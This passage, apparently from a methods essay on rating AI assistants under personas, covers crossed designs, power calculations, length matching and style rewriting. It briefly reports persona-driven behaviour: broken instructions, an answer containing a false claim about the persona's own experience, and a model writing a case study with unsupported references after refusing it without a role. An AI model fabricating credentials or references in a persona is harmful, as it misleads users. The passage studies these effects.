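The table relates each design to the three ways a persona can raise a rating: taste, inference from style, and a change in content. The costs are based on the payments reported in the studies and exclude recruitment fees and researchers' time.

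| Design | What it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions on one form | Taste, by giving it a question of its own; inference only if raters can spot errors | Wu and Aji: helped GPT-4, but not the crowd, and changed little for experts | Several judgements per pair instead of one |
| One question per rater | Inference from one criterion to another | Wu and Aji: helped GPT-4 judge accuracy; no test with people found | A separate group of raters for each question |
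| Expert raters | Inference | Wu and Aji: a gap of 270 points between correct and badly wrong answers, against 66 for the crowd | Higher pay; experts judged 200 pairs and the crowd 5,280 |
| Quizzes and hidden test items | Misread criteria and careless rating | In use, but no comparison found | About £0.90 per dialogue for three raters in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, plus experts to check the test items |
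| More time, or payment for accuracy | Inference | No comparison found | Longer sessions or bonuses, and verified answers for the bonuses |
| Sources or fact-checking aids | Inference | No comparison found | Time to check each claim |
| Demographically balanced raters, several questions | Whose tastes count; questions partly separate taste from task performance | Petrova and colleagues: ranks differ by age and by criterion | £2.25 per 15-minute session, or about £54,000 for some 24,000 comparisons |
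| Outcome measures beside ratings | Taste and inference; a change in content counts by its results | Morabito and colleagues: a model's description changed ratings but not the quality of the work | A task with a checkable result, and someone to score it |

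## Testing each system under several personas

If a system has the same manner in every answer, style control can't separate the system's strength from the appeal of that manner. An evaluator who can write the persona prompts can avoid this problem with a crossed design, which means giving every system every persona and having people rate all the combinations.

### Separating system, persona and interaction

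Suppose an evaluator compares systems A and B, each with a plain prompt and with a prompt to act as a cheerful friend. All four versions answer the same questions. The evaluator randomly assigns versions to raters, because otherwise people who enjoy cheerful assistants might mostly rate cheerful ones. The evaluator also doesn't tell raters which model or prompt produced an answer, so a system's reputation is unlikely to affect the ratings.

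On the log-odds scale, the strength of each version is a sum:

strength = system + persona + interaction.

The system effect is A's average lead over B across the two personas. The persona effect is the average amount the cheerful prompt adds to a system's strength. The interaction is how much more the prompt adds to one system than to the other. If the interaction is zero, A leads B by the same margin under both personas, but if it is large enough, A can lead under one persona and trail under the other.

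An evaluator who uses pairwise votes must include some pairs with different personas, such as plain A against cheerful A, to find out whether people like the cheerful friend persona. If both answers in every pair have the same persona, its average effect cancels out, and the votes show only how far A leads B under each persona.

### A reanalysis of the Turing-test counts

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both with and without a persona, so their Turing test has a crossed structure. The table is a reanalysis of their published counts, pooled over the two five-minute studies. It shows each machine's wins and losses against human witnesses, with the log-odds in brackets.

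| | With persona | Without persona | Added by persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 185–69 (0.99) | 50–91 (−0.60) | 1.59 |
| LLaMa | 139–108 (0.25) | 47–76 (−0.48) | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.5's lead | 0.73 | −0.12 | 0.85 |

The persona added 1.59 to GPT-4.5's log-odds and 0.73 to LLaMa's, so the interaction is about 0.85. Its standard error is the square root of the summed reciprocals of all eight counts, or about 0.32. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 1.48. The persona therefore probably helped GPT-4.5 more than LLaMa, but how much more is uncertain.

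With the persona, GPT-4.5 led LLaMa by 0.73, with an interval of 0.36 to 1.11. Without it, the interval for GPT-4.5's lead was −0.62 to 0.38, so the two were statistically indistinguishable, though either could have had a modest advantage.

The interaction was 0.93 among undergraduates (standard error 0.51) and 0.72 among Prolific workers (standard error 0.42). Neither estimate is conclusive alone, but their weighted average is 0.81, close to the pooled figure, so pooling the studies does not explain the interaction.

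The standard error wrongly treats all 765 games as independent. Each interrogator played one game against each model with the persona but met only one of the two models without it, so mostly different people judged the two models without the persona. A fuller analysis would add a term for each interrogator's skill, using the game-by-game data that Jones and Bergen have published.

These results measure which witness seemed human, not which assistant people prefer, but preference rankings may also change with the persona. Publishing a ranking for each persona is therefore safer than publishing a single average, which is useful only if the tested personas resemble those users will meet, in roughly the same proportions. Testing two prompts can reveal an interaction between system and persona, but it can't show how a system would do under other personas a developer might choose.

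### How many votes are needed

Small differences in preference take many votes to detect. Suppose A really wins 55% of votes against B, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50% at the usual two-sided 5% significance level. The approximate number of independent votes is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/0.05² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called power. The 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the two answers are equally popular, and the 0.05 is the difference to be detected.

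Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many votes. If A wins 55% of votes under one persona and 50% under another, the evaluator needs about 1,560 votes under each, or 3,100 in total, to detect the difference. The total is higher because each win rate comes from only half the votes, and chance errors in both rates affect the difference. At the £2.25 per session that Petrova and colleagues paid for HUMAINE, 780 comparisons would cost about £1,800 and 3,100 would cost about £7,000, before recruitment fees.

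Larger interactions take fewer votes to detect. If A's win rate falls from 55% under one persona to 45% under another, about 780 votes in total are enough to show that it changed. But showing that A leads under the first persona and trails under the second takes about 780 votes per persona. In the Turing test, 765 games were enough to detect an interaction because the persona helped one model much more than the other.

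Collecting several votes from each person usually raises the total number of votes needed. If each person casts m votes on the same comparison, and any two of their votes have a correlation of r, the total must grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With four votes each and a correlation of 0.1, the total rises from 780 to about 1,020. The evaluator also needs many different questions, because 780 votes on ten questions mainly show which system answers those ten better.

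### Matching answers on length

Comparing only answers of similar length takes less work. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this with AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval has one reference answer to each question, averaging 364 words. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five for each question, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and compared each system's answer with the reference in the same band.

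Like Dubois and colleagues, Hu and colleagues told models to be concise or detailed. Their evaluation, AdapAlpaca, uses GPT-4 as its judge, but 25 experts in language models also compared the answers. The table shows how often the experts preferred each model's answers to the references.

| Model and instruction | Usual reference | Length-matched reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
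| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5% | 40.0% |

Matching cut the gap between detailed and concise answers from 51 points to 26 for GPT-4, but only from 40 to 35 for Llama and from 36 to 31 for Qwen. The concise answers may have left out things people wanted. The bands are also wide, so a 50-word answer is still compared with references that average 146 words.

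Hu and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4's win rates under AdapAlpaca were within about one percentage point of the human win rates. This suggests that GPT-4 can stand in for these raters when lengths are matched, though style may still influence both. They also criticise the statistical length correction because its results differ from human win rates. This objection is weak, because the correction is meant to remove the effect of length on people's judgements too.

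Matching also means that a system is compared with different references whenever its answers get longer or shorter. With GPT-4 as judge, the shortest references beat AlpacaEval's usual ones 21% of the time, while those of 600 to 800 words beat them 71%. Some of this difference comes from GPT-4's bias toward longer answers, but the short references may also be easier to beat for other reasons. Win rates from different length bands are therefore hard to compare.

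The evaluator could instead compare only pairs of answers from the two systems that have similar lengths. But if a talkative persona nearly always writes more, few pairs will remain, and they may come from unusual questions. Matching on length also doesn't control for differences in tone, emoji use or confidence.

### Rewriting every answer in one style

A language model can remove more of these differences by rewriting all the answers in one style before people rate them. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used this method in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* to compare research proposals from 49 human experts with proposals from an AI system. All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model then gave them the same writing style and format. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing their source and rated the AI system's ideas as more novel than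 the experts'.

In a small separate test, experts tried to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones and were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The rewriting and template therefore seem to have hidden the source well. But reviewers saw only rewritten proposals, so the study can't show how much the original style would have affected their ratings.

Rewriting is useful only if it preserves content. In Si and colleagues' study, the first author checked every human proposal to make sure nothing had been lost. This manual check was not independent, and it would be slow for thousands of chat answers.

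In *A Recipe For Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models* (2021), professional raters judged single sentences that a language model had rewritten in unusual styles, and scored the model almost as highly as human writers for preserving meaning. A chat answer contains many more facts and qualifications than one sentence, so a model has more opportunities to change the meaning when it rewrites a whole answer.

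Checking only whether a rewrite keeps the general meaning can also miss small changes. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had language models rewrite users' requests in the voices of invented people. A model acting as judge found that 96.6% of the rewrites kept the user's intent. Under a stricter classification that also looked for additions, omissions and changes of scope, only about three in four rewrites asked for exactly the same thing as the original, although nearly all kept the core request. A second model and people checking blind agreed with the stricter classification.

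Doan and colleagues rewrote requests rather than answers, and added personas instead of removing them, so their error rate may not apply here. But a small addition or omission could easily decide a vote between two similar answers. They also hid quotations, code, web addresses and numbers from the rewriting model, put them back afterwards, and retried any rewrite that had lost one. The same precaution would work for answers.

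The instructions given to the rewriting model can cause it to remove content. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a study of automatic judges, includes prompts for changing only the style of an answer and leaving factual errors alone. Leaving errors alone is sensible, because correcting them would help the weaker system most. But the prompt for concise answers also includes an instruction to cut "helpful tips and commentary". That instruction would probably remove the reheating advice from the master baker's answer about bread, and some voters might have chosen the answer for that advice.

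A rewriting model also has its own style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured 13 features of style before and after three models rewrote personal stories. When just asked to rewrite, the models shifted these features by 1.16 standard deviations on average, about as much as when asked to improve the stories. Asking them to preserve the writer's voice only reduced the shift to 0.76, and the size of the shift varied between models. An evaluator should therefore put every answer through the same model, even those that already look plain, because rewriting only the persona's answers would add another difference between the versions.

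### When the persona changes the content

Even a perfect rewrite keeps any content that the persona added and does not restore what it removed. The table shows the size of these changes for four of the models that Ji and colleagues tested with and without a role. A language model scored answers from 1 to 5 on expert depth and on completeness, which is how fully a plan, program or document included the steps and parts it needed. The last column gives the share of answers that followed every explicit instruction.

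| Model | Completeness, without and with role | Expert depth, without and with role | Instructions followed, without and with role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3.78 → 4.58 | 3.24 → 4.20 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.89 → 4.40 | 3.45 → 3.83 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.16 → 4.35 | 3.28 → 3.80 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.05 → 3.82 | 3.26 → 3.25 | 74.9% → 58.0% |

The role improved completeness and depth for three of the four models but made all four much worse at following instructions. It also moved Qwen from last place to first in completeness, while Claude fell from second place to last.

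Qwen3.5 397B was also the judge, so its own rise needs independent support. Ji and colleagues had three models from other companies rescore 200 pairs of Qwen's answers. All three scored the answers given with the role as more complete, by 0.52 to 0.63 points. They also scored them higher on expert depth, though Claude Opus 4.8 did so by only 0.05 points. Their scores differed on whether the role raised or lowered accuracy. Since they rescored only Qwen's answers, the order of the four models still depends on Qwen as judge.

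The three human annotators' completeness scores correlated with the judge's at 0.82 to 0.86, which is good evidence that the judge applied this criterion much as people would. However, the annotators worked through a checklist, and a voter choosing freely might not notice a missing step, or might care more about the broken instruction.

Length explains only part of the gains. When Ji and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the average gain among the Qwen models fell from 0.69 to 0.23 points for completeness and from 0.97 to 0.46 for depth. An evaluator who matched answers on length would therefore still be comparing different content.

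Two of Ji and colleagues' examples show why rewriting can't solve this either. In one, a user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German text, and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an explanation that contained commas. Rewriting might remove the commas, but it would also hide a failure the evaluator may want to count. In the other, a model refused to write a medical case study without a role, but as a "medical researcher" it wrote a detailed one with unsupported references. Rewriting both responses in a common style would not make the refusal comparable with the case study.

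The persona effect in a crossed design is therefore the effect of the whole prompt, including any change in content. This is the right quantity for a developer deciding whether to release an assistant with that persona, but not for a researcher who wants to know how much tone alone affects ratings.

A researcher could combine the crossed design with rewriting by taking the answers a system gives with and without a persona and rewriting each in both a plain style and the persona's style. For the bread question, this would produce the plain advice and the baker's advice, each in a plain voice and in a baker's voice. Randomly assigning raters to these four versions would separate the effect of the baker's extra advice from the effect of his voice. Cheng and colleagues did something similar when they varied an assistant's tone separately from its verdict on a quarrel. The method depends on accurate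 rewriting, and some features are hard to classify as either style or content. For example, the baker's claim of thirty years at the oven is part of his voice, but it is also a false statement of fact.
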